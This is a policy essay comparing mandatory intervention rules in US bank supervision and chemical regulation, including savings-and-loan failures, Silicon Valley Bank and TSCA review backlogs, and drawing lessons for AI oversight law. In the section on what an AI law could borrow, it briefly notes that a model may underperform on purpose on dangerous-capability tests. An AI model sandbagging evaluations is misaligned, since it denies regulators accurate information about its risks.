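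Congress might displace the state audits before they begin. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released before the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expected such a clause to affect the California, New York and Illinois laws most. The draft would have required outside verification every six months, more often than Illinois does, but the federal government could have delayed or weakened those checks nationwide.

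## Bank supervision before and after mandatory intervention rules

American bank supervisors have worked under both permissive and mandatory triggers. In the 1980s they could mostly decide when to close an insolvent institution, and they often waited years. A 1991 law requires them to act when a bank's capital falls below set levels, and generally gives them 90 days to close a bank that has almost no capital left. Hundreds of banks have failed since then, so the effects of the change are unusually well documented.

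### Insolvent savings and loans in the 1980s

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took in short-term savings and lent the money as mortgages, often at a fixed rate for 30 years. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, thrifts had to pay savers more than they earned on their old mortgages. At market prices, many thrifts' mortgages were worth less than the thrifts owed, but their official accounts still showed positive capital (assets minus debts).

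The Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which regulated thrifts, could have closed the insolvent ones. Instead it cut the minimum capital requirement from 5% to 3% by 1982 and accepted accounting methods that made weak thrifts look healthier. Closing every insolvent thrift would have cost far more than the thrift insurance fund held. The Board also hoped that interest rates would fall and rescue the thrifts, and some did recover this way. Thrifts also had political support in Congress. In 1987, five senators met regulators who were examining Lincoln Savings, a California thrift whose owner had raised money for the senators. Regulators did not seize Lincoln until 1989.

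Waiting to close an insolvent thrift was dangerous because its owners had little left to lose. Suppose a thrift owes insured savers $100 million and has assets worth $95 million. If the regulator closes it today, the insurance fund loses $5 million. If it stays open, its owners might back a property venture with an even chance of gaining $10 million or losing $20 million. If the venture succeeds, the owners keep $5 million, and if it fails, the fund loses $25 million. The venture loses money on average, but the owners would still want to try it, and the fund's expected loss rises from $5 million to $12.5 million.

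Cleaning up the failed thrifts eventually cost about $150 billion, most of it paid by taxpayers. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 1991 that delays in closing them had roughly doubled the cost, though any such estimate depends on what one assumes prompt closure would have cost.

Supervisors of ordinary banks were also slow. *Bank Supervision* (1991), by the congressional audit agency GAO (now the Government Accountability Office), examined 72 cases of banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. The regulators could choose from many enforcement actions but preferred to work informally with the banks. In about half the cases, supervision neither improved the bank's capital nor corrected the underlying problem. By then the banks' own insurance fund was also at risk of insolvency, which GAO described as one of the catalysts for reform.

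### What the 1991 law requires

Congress called the new system "prompt corrective action". Under the U.S. Code, regulators must sort banks into five categories by capital and respond more severely in each lower one. The statute sets the consequences but leaves most of the thresholds to the regulators.

Regulators use several ratios to measure a bank's capital. The leverage ratio divides its core (Tier 1) capital, which is mostly shareholders' equity, by its total assets. The risk-based ratios give safer assets less weight, so a government bond requires less capital than a business loan. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) listed the thresholds below, some of which regulators have since raised.

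| Category | Total risk-based / Tier 1 risk-based / leverage ratio, 2011 | What is mandatory | What is optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | At least 10% / 6% / 5% | The bank may not pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalized | The regulator may move an unsound bank down one category |
| Adequately capitalized | At least 8% / 4% / 4% | The same limit on dividends | The regulator may treat an unsound bank as undercapitalized in some respects |
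| Undercapitalized | Below 8%, 4% or 4% | The bank submits a plan to restore its capital and limits its growth; the regulator monitors it closely | The regulator may take measures from the next category |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6%, 3% or 3% | The regulator takes at least one action from a list; executives' bonuses need its approval | The regulator mostly chooses which action |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | The regulator closes the bank or takes it over within 90 days, or documents a better alternative | The regulator may choose the alternative if the deposit insurer agrees |

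A bank must meet all three ratios to belong to either of the top two categories, and missing any one makes it undercapitalized. The law presumes that the regulator will take certain actions against a significantly undercapitalized bank, including forcing it to sell shares or merge, unless the regulator determines that they would not help.

The regulator can avoid the 90-day duty only if it writes down why the alternative is better and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which pays insured depositors when a bank fails, agrees. That decision expires after another 90 days. Unless the regulator makes a new one, someone must take over the bank, so an official who does nothing breaks the law.

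If the bank is still critically undercapitalized on average during the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it first reached that level, the regulator must appoint a receiver to wind it up. The only exception is for a bank that has positive net worth, sustainable earnings, a shrinking share of bad loans and a plan it is following. For the exception to apply, the heads of the regulator and the FDIC must also both certify that they do not expect the bank to fail.

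### Lakeside Bank runs out of capital

Lakeside, an invented bank, has $1 billion in assets and $60 million in capital at the end of March. Its leverage ratio is 6%, so it is well capitalized. For simplicity, assume that its other ratios always put it in the same category as its leverage ratio does, and that everyone learns the figures on the last day of each quarter.

By June 30 Lakeside has lost $15 million on property loans. Its capital is $45 million and its capital ratio is 4.6%, which makes it adequately capitalized. It can keep lending, but a $6 million dividend would now be illegal because it would push the ratio just below 4%.

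On September 30 the ratio is 3.9%. Lakeside is now undercapitalized, has to stop growing, and generally has 45 days, until November 14, to submit a plan. The regulator then has about 60 days, until around January 13, to respond. But by December 31, Lakeside has $28 million left and a ratio of 2.9%, so it is significantly undercapitalized before the regulator has to rule on the plan. The regulator must now act, and orders Lakeside to sell shares. Few investors want to buy them, since closure would wipe out their investment.

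On March 31, a year after the story began, Lakeside has $18 million, or 1.9% of its assets. The regulator has until June 29 to close it or get the FDIC's agreement to something else. An alternative could last until late September, or until late December if the regulator renewed it once. If Lakeside's average from January to March of the next year were still below the threshold, the regulator would have to appoint a receiver unless the exception applied.

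Lakeside's accounts still show that it owns $18 million more than it owes. But according to GAO, the median bank that failed after going through this process between 2006 and 2010 cost the insurance fund 27.7% of the bank's assets. For Lakeside, that would be about $265 million.

### Did the duty reduce losses?

The rules were meant to make banks more careful before they reached a threshold. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to avoid the mandatory steps. The economists Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques found in 2001 that banks had raised their capital ratios in response to the rules without taking on more credit risk to compensate. The strong economy of the 1990s also helped. Bank failures fell from 180 in 1992 to four in 2004, and none occurred between June 2004 and January 2007, so the rules for closing banks went largely untested.

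The financial crisis tested the mandatory intervention rules. GAO followed all banks that fell into the lowest three categories between January 2006 and September 2010 and matched them with FDIC records of failures and losses.

| Outcome by September 2010 | Banks |
|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
| Still undercapitalized or on the FDIC's list of problem banks | 223 |
| Dissolved, often by merger, with little or no loss to the fund | 46 |
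| Open and on neither list | 30 |
| Total | 569 |

Only about one in 20 had clearly recovered. All 270 failures in the table cost the insurance fund money, although a main purpose of the law was to prevent such losses. The median loss on these failures was 27.7% of assets, close to the 29.1% for another 25 banks that failed without going through the process because they were never classed as undercapitalized. After GAO adjusted for the banks' financial condition before they failed, going through the process was associated with losses 1 to 3 percentage points lower, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

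This is disappointing, but it doesn't show that the law was useless. The 25 banks also operated under the 1991 law and may have held extra capital because of it, so they aren't evidence of what would have happened without the law. The comparison also leaves out banks that stayed healthy because they wanted to avoid the thresholds. The FDIC and the Federal Reserve objected that GAO had studied an exceptionally bad period, when weak banks could hardly raise capital. GAO replied, reasonably, that the rules matter most in such periods.

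Officials seem to have done what the law required. The Federal Reserve's inspector general and two others reported that regulators had implemented the rules appropriately (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011). They attributed the poor results to the sudden economic decline and the limits of a system based on capital. The State Department declined to decide whether a coup had taken place in Egypt, but a bank regulator can hardly do the same when the test is whether a capital ratio has fallen below 2%.

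The duty also helped officials who wanted to act. Regulators told GAO that it gave state officials a basis for closing banks despite heavy pressure to hold off, and a procedure to follow when few of them had ever closed one. The 90 days' notice gave potential buyers time to inspect a failing bank, which FDIC officials said led to higher bids.

### Why capital fell too late

Capital is a lagging indicator of a bank's problems. A bank can carry a loan at close to full value until it recognizes that the borrower may not repay, and its managers have a strong incentive to delay doing so. By the time the loss reduces capital, the bank may have hundreds of similar loans. In GAO's study, nearly half the banks that failed had been undercapitalized for two quarters or less, and 40% of those that went through the process had skipped the first of the three low capital categories.

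Other figures worsened earlier. At the end of 2007, overdue and other troubled loans and repossessed property made up 3.2% of assets at banks that later failed, compared with 1% at healthy ones. Most of the failures came in 2009 and 2010. GAO built a statistical model that combined these assets with capital, earnings, easily sold securities, unstable funding and the concentration of lending in a few sectors. For early 2008, the model estimated an average 20% chance of failure within a year for banks that later failed without triggering the rules, compared with about 3% for healthy banks.

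Of 252 failed banks that GAO checked, 82.5% had been on supervisors' watch list within two years of failing, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. During that time, supervisors could issue orders without waiting for the mandatory thresholds. GAO looked for the first enforcement action at 136 failed banks for which it had detailed reviews. Among the 60 that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had faced no action until their last 180 days, and 28% had faced none until their last 90. Supervisors acted sooner as the crisis went on, and these shares fell to 22% and 8% for later failures.

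Congress had tried to cover this gap in 1991 with a companion section, designed for early intervention, on standards for matters such as management, asset quality and earnings. It originally required regulators to set numerical standards for asset quality and earnings, but a 1994 law gave them back considerable discretion over how and when to use the section. GAO later found that regulators had made limited use of it and preferred other enforcement tools.

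GAO recommended that regulators consider adding earlier mandatory triggers. *Fixing prompt corrective action* (Kupiec, 2016) promoted a ratio based on nonperforming assets as an early warning. An earlier trigger would catch more banks that were going to survive. If GAO's model is well calibrated, about four out of five banks with a 20% risk score would still be open a year later. Closing all five would be unreasonable, but requiring them to stop growing or explain their lending might be sensible. The FDIC worried about unintended consequences, and regulators in the 1990s had tried and failed to find a reliable measure of loan concentration for the capital rules.

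### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology startups and their investors. Its assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021, and it put much of the new money into long-term bonds. More than 94% of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so its customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value, as the thrifts' mortgages had around 1980.

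On March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold bonds at a $1.8 billion loss and wanted to raise capital. Customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion the next day and another $100 billion on March 10, when California's regulator closed the bank. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) cites an estimated cost to the insurance fund of about $16.1 billion.

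The bank never triggered the mandatory rules because it counted as well capitalized. It reported $15.5 billion in equity at the end of 2022, roughly 7% of its assets. But accounting rules let a bank ignore market losses on bonds it intends to hold until they mature, and this bank's losses on such bonds were by then about as large as its equity. A trigger based on market values would have required supervisors to act months earlier, but it would also have required them to act on other banks with large paper losses, many of which survived.

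Supervisors had found many problems at the bank under their discretionary powers. In November 2021 they sent it six findings about how it managed the risk of running short of cash. They considered downgrading its governance rating that autumn but decided they needed more evidence, and did not downgrade it until August 17, 2022. The downgrade created a rebuttable presumption that they would take an informal enforcement action. That action was still in draft when the bank failed 205 days after the downgrade, with 31 supervisory findings open. The draft had no deadline, and officials from several bodies had to review it.

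In its own review, the Federal Reserve found several reasons for the delay. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof, although no formal policy required this. In 2021 they dropped a planned action on the bank's technology because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* adds that supervisors treated strong profits as making up for weak risk management. They also held off on citing the bank for having no chief risk officer because it was looking for one.

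These two failures need different remedies. An enforcement deadline would have dealt with the unfinished draft but would not have revealed a danger that supervisors had missed. They had rated the bank's liquidity "Strong" until 2021, and even in August 2022 they did not think its safety was threatened. A better numerical trigger might have exposed the bond losses, but it would have had to take effect well before March 9, because a 90-day deadline is no use against a run that takes two days.

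The Federal Reserve has since changed how it supervises banks, and some of the changes would have eased the pressure on Silicon Valley Bank. Under the rating system that applied in 2022, a large bank's holding company lost its "well managed" status if any one of three ratings was deficient. In November 2025, the Fed changed the system so that a single "Deficient-1" rating, which is what Silicon Valley Bank's holding company had, no longer has that effect.

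In June 2026, the Fed finished reorganizing its supervision division to concentrate on core financial risks (PYMNTS, *Fed Reshapes Bank Oversight Unit to Target Core Financial Risks*, 2026). That focus might have directed more attention to Silicon Valley Bank's bonds and less to its paperwork. *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) describes a further plan to divide supervision into five regions, each with one leader. Fewer people might then need to approve an enforcement action. But the Fed also plans to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards. When it did this in 2018, it delayed closer supervision of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years.

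### What an AI law could borrow

Capital ratios are imperfect, but banks calculate them every quarter under common rules, which is largely why regulators carried out their duty to intervene. AI has no equivalent measure. Developers can count the computing operations used in training, but that measures a model's size better than its danger. Tests of dangerous capabilities are more relevant, but developers use different ones, and a model may underperform on purpose. An AI law that copied the 90-day closure rule without an agreed measure would leave officials free to avoid making the finding that triggers it.

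GAO could also compare 295 failed banks with thousands that survived to estimate how many false alarms an earlier trigger would cause. Nobody can do this for AI catastrophes. Near misses are the best substitute, which is a good reason to make developers report them. But three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in California's law require actual harm, so they are lagging indicators, as capital is for banks.

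The FDIC, which insures bank deposits, must also agree before another regulator can keep a critically undercapitalized bank open, and its fund bears the loss if that turns out to be a mistake. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could ignore a referral without anyone's agreement, and the department would not pay for any resulting harm. Congress could require the Secretary to first get written agreement from an agency that would have to deal with the consequences, such as the one responsible for protecting critical infrastructure. That agency would have no fund at risk, but it would have its own reasons to worry about delay.

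Gradual intervention may suit AI better than it suits banks. Supervisors have good reason to hesitate before closing a bank, because closure is usually permanent and even a rumor of it can start a run. But an official can lift a restriction on an AI model the following week. A first warning sign could therefore require a modest response, such as closer monitoring or a pause in expanding access, with a full halt required only after a more certain finding. These steps would have to follow one another much faster than banks' quarterly reports do, since a developer can release a new model within weeks.

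Under the 1991 law, when a bank failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, the regulator's inspector general must investigate the regulator's supervision and report within six months. This requirement doesn't depend on any measure of danger. GAO used such reviews to find out how late enforcement had come, and one of them documented what supervisors did at Silicon Valley Bank. An AI law could require the same kind of review after any serious incident, including an account of every warning the overseer had received and how it responded.

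## US chemical reviews before and after 2016

Congress also replaced discretion with duties in chemical regulation, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has missed most of its new deadlines. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), a company could start making a new chemical if EPA did nothing for 90 days, and EPA could leave most older chemicals alone indefinitely. Amendments passed in 2016 require EPA to make a finding on every new chemical and to keep a minimum number of existing ones under evaluation.

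### Forty years of the 1976 law

The 1976 law used "shall" more often than its results suggest. Environmental Defense Fund's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (2016), a marked-up copy of the statute, shows the old wording beside the new. Under the old wording, EPA had to require tests if it found that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. It had to restrict a chemical if it found that the chemical did pose such a risk. But it had no general duty to look for dangerous chemicals, so it could avoid both obligations by making no finding.

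Unless companies made a chemical in large quantities, EPA also needed some evidence of risk before it could make them test the chemical for risk. GAO told Congress in 2009 that EPA had required tests on about 200 of the roughly 62,000 chemicals that were on the market when its reviews began. It had restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals, and that number had not grown by 2016.

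One of the five was asbestos. After ten years of preparation, EPA issued a ban on nearly all asbestos products in 1989. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). TSCA required EPA to choose the "least burdensome" restriction that gave adequate protection, and the court held that EPA had not properly considered milder options. The judges also objected to the cost, which for some products was $200 million to $300 million to save about seven lives over 13 years.

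EPA banned no other existing chemical under that section before Congress rewrote it. It had used its strongest power against a well-known carcinogen and lost, so it had little reason to expect a better result with a less notorious chemical. The short list of restrictions is therefore weak evidence that officials neglect discretionary powers.

EPA's inaction on new chemicals is harder to excuse. According to GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), EPA made formal determinations on only about 20% of companies' notices before the amendments. Staff may have looked at many of the others and seen no problem, but outsiders could not tell which chemicals they had cleared and which they had barely examined.

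### What became mandatory

| | 1976 law | After the 2016 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Finding on a new chemical | Optional | Required for each one |
| No decision after 90 days | The company may start production | The company has to keep waiting |
| Existing chemicals under evaluation | No general minimum | 10 within 180 days, and at least 20 high-priority ones within three and a half years |
| Time to evaluate an existing chemical | No general deadline | 3 years, plus up to 6 months |
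| Time to restrict one that poses an unreasonable risk | No general deadline | A proposed rule within 1 year and a final rule within 2 |
| Strength of the restriction | The least burdensome that gives adequate protection | Enough to remove the unreasonable risk |

Each time EPA finishes evaluating a high-priority chemical, it must choose another, even if it has already met the minimum. Under the old law, a lack of data had protected a chemical from regulation. Under the U.S. Code (2019), however, EPA "shall designate" a chemical as high-priority if it still lacks enough information to set a priority at the end of an extension.

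The amendments also require EPA to ignore costs when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable, though it still considers them when choosing a restriction. They let the agency order tests without writing a rule each time and charge companies fees to cover up to a quarter of the program's costs.

If EPA misses the 90-day deadline for a new chemical, the only consequence for the agency is that it must refund the company's fee, according to Environmental Defense Fund's *Myths and Facts on the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*. This penalty is odd because EPA misses deadlines because it lacks money, and refunds leave it with less.

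### New chemicals: most reviews run late

GAO's counts show how quickly EPA completed reviews of standard notices for new chemicals, and what it decided:

| Year of decision | Decisions | Within 90 days | More than 180 days | Allowed without restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 322 | 7% | 53% | 12% |
| 2018 | 207 | 3% | 89% | 27% |
| 2019 | 292 | 14% | 69% | 82% |
| 2020 | 237 | 8% | 70% | 55% |
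| 2021 | 85 | 6% | 71% | 42% |
| 2022, to May 16 | 20 | 0% | 90% | 20% |

Of these 1,163 decisions, 13 kept a chemical off the market until the company supplied more information, and none prohibited one outright. EPA usually relied on restrictions, such as limits on production or use. Some companies may also have withdrawn chemicals they expected EPA to reject.

EPA denies that it missed these deadlines. Its regulations let a company voluntarily suspend the 90-day period, and EPA told GAO that it had obtained suspensions in almost all the late cases. It found only 22 exceptions in six years, which it attributed to data-entry errors. A company has little reason to refuse a suspension, because it cannot start production without a finding and a rushed official might impose tighter restrictions. The statute also lets EPA extend the period by up to 90 days for good cause, but EPA must publish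 its reasons, and a court can review them. EPA had used that procedure once by early 2023.

The delays have continued. EPA completed 135 reviews in fiscal year 2025, down from 165 the year before, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. Duvall, Carra and colleagues (2026) report in *TSCA Mid-Year Update* that EPA had a backlog of 571 submissions of all kinds by June 1, 2026, only 13 fewer than in January.

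EPA has made faster progress with chemicals that companies make in small amounts, up to 10,000 kilograms a year, which qualify for a 30-day review. EPA (2025) announced in August that it had increased its risk assessments for these chemicals from 15 a month to 53, which it attributed to process improvements. The monthly totals don't show whether the assessments are as thorough as before.

### Existing chemicals: ten evaluations and five rules

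EPA started the first ten evaluations on time and found an unreasonable risk in all ten. It finished the one on methylene chloride, a paint-stripping solvent, by the extended deadline of June 2020, and finished the others between two and seven months late. By February 2023, EPA had proposed a rule for one of the ten chemicals and finalized none, although most of the final rules were already due.

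EPA issued five final rules in 2024. As of late June 2026, it had proposed three more but not finalized them, and had not proposed the last two. The evaluation of 1-bromopropane, another solvent, dates from August 2020, so a final rule was due in August 2022. EPA proposed one in August 2024 and had not finalized it almost two years later.

The next 20 evaluations, which EPA began in December 2019, went worse. They were due by June 2023, even with the six-month extension, but EPA completed the first in September 2024 and had completed ten by the end of June 2026. A consent decree (a court-enforced settlement) required it to finish the other ten by December 31, 2026.

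Outsiders can sue EPA for missing a TSCA deadline, and the deadlines are specific enough to pass the test in *Norton*. Court supervision seems to have helped in at least one case. Another decree required EPA to finish evaluating older uses of asbestos, such as insulation already in buildings, by December 1, 2024, and EPA finished at about that time. It then missed the statutory deadline of December 2025 for proposing a rule.

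The Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization sued in April 2026. Two months later, EPA invoked a power to extend the deadline and promised a proposal by June 3, 2027. The lawsuit may have prompted EPA to name a date, but that date is a year and a half after the original deadline.

A finished rule can also fail in court. The Ninth Circuit sent back EPA's rule on the flame retardant decaBDE in May 2026 because EPA had not justified leaving some sources of exposure unregulated. In September, the Fifth Circuit canceled the methylene chloride rule and the risk finding behind it. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) explains that EPA needs "substantial evidence" for its decisions under TSCA, a stricter standard than usual, and that the court found its risk assessment unsupported. The same court had struck down EPA's asbestos ban 35 years earlier, and it rejected the methylene chloride rule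 even though Congress had since removed the "least burdensome" test that defeated the ban. An agency with several overdue rules therefore risks losing in court if it tries to catch up by doing each one less carefully.

EPA can also weaken a rule after issuing it. *EPA pushes back safety requirements for 2 chemicals* (Borst, 2026) reports that in July the agency gave companies more time to install air monitoring and safety equipment. The 2016 amendments set a deadline for issuing a rule, but they did not stop a later administration from postponing the date companies must comply.

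### Too few people for the duty

EPA officials told GAO that they had missed deadlines mainly because they lacked staff and money. The toxics office had the equivalent of 305 full-time employees in fiscal year 2022 and estimated that it needed 374. In June of that year, its new-chemicals division had two human health assessors, the specialists who judge whether a chemical could harm people.

A shortage of 69 people out of 374, or about 18%, could make nine reviews in ten late because unfinished work accumulates. Suppose an office receives 100 notices a year, can finish 82, and takes them in order. The queue grows by 18 a year. After about 13 and a half months, it contains 20 notices, and each new one waits 90 days before its review begins. From then on, every review is late, even if the staff keep working at the same pace. EPA officials thought the new-chemicals program had an even larger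 shortage, with only half the resources it needed.

Congress gave EPA many more duties in 2016 but kept the program's funding roughly level for six years. Fees raised less than lawmakers had planned. EPA said its first fee rule brought in about 13% of a cost estimate that was too low.

Late work can also delay EPA's fees. Manufacturers of a high-priority chemical together owe about $4.3 million for its evaluation, and half of that is due 180 days after EPA publishes the evaluation's final scope. EPA chose five such chemicals in December 2024 but had published none of the final scopes by June 2026, so it was still waiting for about $10.7 million in first payments. Its authority to charge any fees was due to expire that September, and Congress extended it only until December 11, 2026 (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*). EPA's budget request for fiscal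 year 2027 would cut the equivalent of 61.2 full-time employees from its TSCA work.

GAO put more weight on poor planning than EPA did, finding that EPA had no long-term plan for recruiting and keeping staff. For fiscal years 2022 through 2025, Congress had let the chemicals office hire up to 25 scientists at a time outside the usual civil-service rules, but the office hired nobody that way in the first year because it had not finished the paperwork. EPA Office of Inspector General (2020) had already blamed the missed June 2020 deadline on a lack of both staff and resource planning.

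Michal Freedhoff, who ran the chemicals office under President Biden, responded to a later GAO report by saying that even "robust strategic plans" would be useless without the resources to carry them out, as Manufacturing Dive reported. She is right that the office needs resources, but the agency cannot blame Congress for all of its vacancies when it has left a special hiring power unused.

### Who is holding up the reviews?

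The chemical industry describes the backlog as a threat to American competitiveness. In May, the American Chemistry Council calculated in *The TSCA Backlog* (2026) that about 92% of roughly 450 pending notices had been waiting for more than 90 days, and 307 for more than a year. Companies cannot use plants built for a delayed chemical and may launch it abroad instead. The trade group also points out that companies submit fewer new chemicals than before 2016. Industry representatives told GAO that new chemicals are typically safer than the ones they replace, in which case a delay keeps people exposed to the older product.

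Health advocates blame the companies. The Environmental Defense Fund examined all 278 cases that had been open for more than a year as of April 2025, and concluded that every one was waiting for the company to act:

| What the case was waiting for | Cases |
|---|---|
| The company disputed EPA's assessment of the risk | 78 |
| The company had not signed an order restricting the chemical | 75 |
| EPA and the company were negotiating the order | 75 |
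| Other action by the company | 50 |

The group also complains that companies often send basic information, such as how many workers will be exposed to a chemical, only after EPA has found a possible risk. EPA then has to redo its assessment, sometimes more than once. EPA officials told GAO the same thing and said this could add months to a review.

These figures weaken the industry's complaint, but "every one" is an overstatement. EPA and the company negotiate an order together, and a company that disputes an assessment may be right. The industry's count has a similar flaw, because it treats a notice that EPA has ignored and one that a company refuses to settle as equally overdue. A public record of when each side was waiting for the other would resolve much of this argument.

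Politicians also blame each other for the backlog. Douglas Troutman, who now runs EPA's chemicals office, told an industry conference that it had grown because the Biden administration focused elsewhere (Kelleher 2026, *EPA Official Touts Controversial TSCA Reforms*). The number of decisions fell sharply in 2021, but EPA also finished at least 86% of its reviews late in every year from 2017 to 2020, during President Trump's first term.

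### How much the duties changed

Under the new default, a company can no longer start making a chemical just because officials were too busy to decide. If Congress had required a finding but kept the old default, most new chemicals since 2017 would have reached the market before EPA made its finding.

The duty to evaluate existing chemicals probably mattered too. EPA completed the first ten evaluations during Trump's first term and found an unreasonable risk every time. The administration was committed to reducing regulation and probably would not have chosen to do this work if the statute had not required it.

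The five final rules are harder to credit to the duty alone, because they all came in 2024, under a president who favored them and after Congress had removed the "least burdensome" test. A duty to restrict chemicals under the old test might only have led to more court defeats like the one over asbestos. But without the duty, EPA might have applied the easier standard to fewer chemicals.

The amendments had much less effect on what EPA would find. The share of new chemicals that it allowed without restrictions rose from 12% in 2017 to 82% in 2019, under the same statute and the same president. Refusals of the small-volume exemption rose from 2 in 2020 to 64 in 2021, when the administration changed. The mix of applications may explain part of these changes, but policy clearly matters. In 2021, for example, EPA stopped assuming that workers always wear proper protective equipment, which changed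 some of its conclusions about eight of the first ten chemicals.

EPA still leaves some of its optional powers unused. The 2016 amendments made it easier for EPA to order tests, but the agency issued no test orders between October 2024 and June 2026. Duvall and colleagues expect it to wait for studies that companies must submit by May 2027. This is a reasonable explanation for the gap, although EPA itself postponed that deadline.

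### If AI reviews have to take weeks

An AI office would have far fewer products to review than EPA does, because only a handful of companies release frontier models. But it would have to work much faster, because a model could be out of date after waiting six months, while a chemical may sell for decades after a three-year review.

An office that hires for its average workload would still finish some tests late. Suppose developers release 24 frontier models a year, and each one takes six evaluators four weeks to test. That is 576 weeks of work, which about 13 people could do in a year of 44 working weeks. Now suppose five developers submit models in the same week, perhaps because each wants to launch before its rivals. Thirteen people can test two models at once, so they finish two after four weeks, two more after eight, and the last after twelve. To test all five within 30 days, the office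 would need 30 evaluators, about as many people as CAISI's entire staff.

With only 13, three of the five models would launch late or, under the default in the June 2026 proposal, without a completed review. Officials could avoid both outcomes by cutting each test to a week and a half, but they might then approve models they had hardly examined. EPA may have had a similar problem in 2019, which was both its fastest year and its most lenient. But that is only one year, and safe chemicals may simply take less time to review.

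Congress could charge AI developers enough to fund the review office for its busiest month instead of its average one, which the companies can afford. The fee should be due when a developer submits a model, so that a late review does not delay funding for the next one. The law should also restrict voluntary suspensions of reviews. A developer that cannot release its model without a finding will usually agree to a suspension, and the official record will then show no missed deadlines. The office could instead publish each suspension, its length, and what information was missing.

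A short review for limited releases, like EPA's 30-day review for small volumes, could also relieve the queue. A developer could offer a new model to a few thousand vetted users while the full review continued. A volume cap works for chemicals because smaller volumes generally mean less exposure. A cap on users would work less well for a model that could help a single user build a weapon, so the office would need to check for that danger before anyone outside the company got access.
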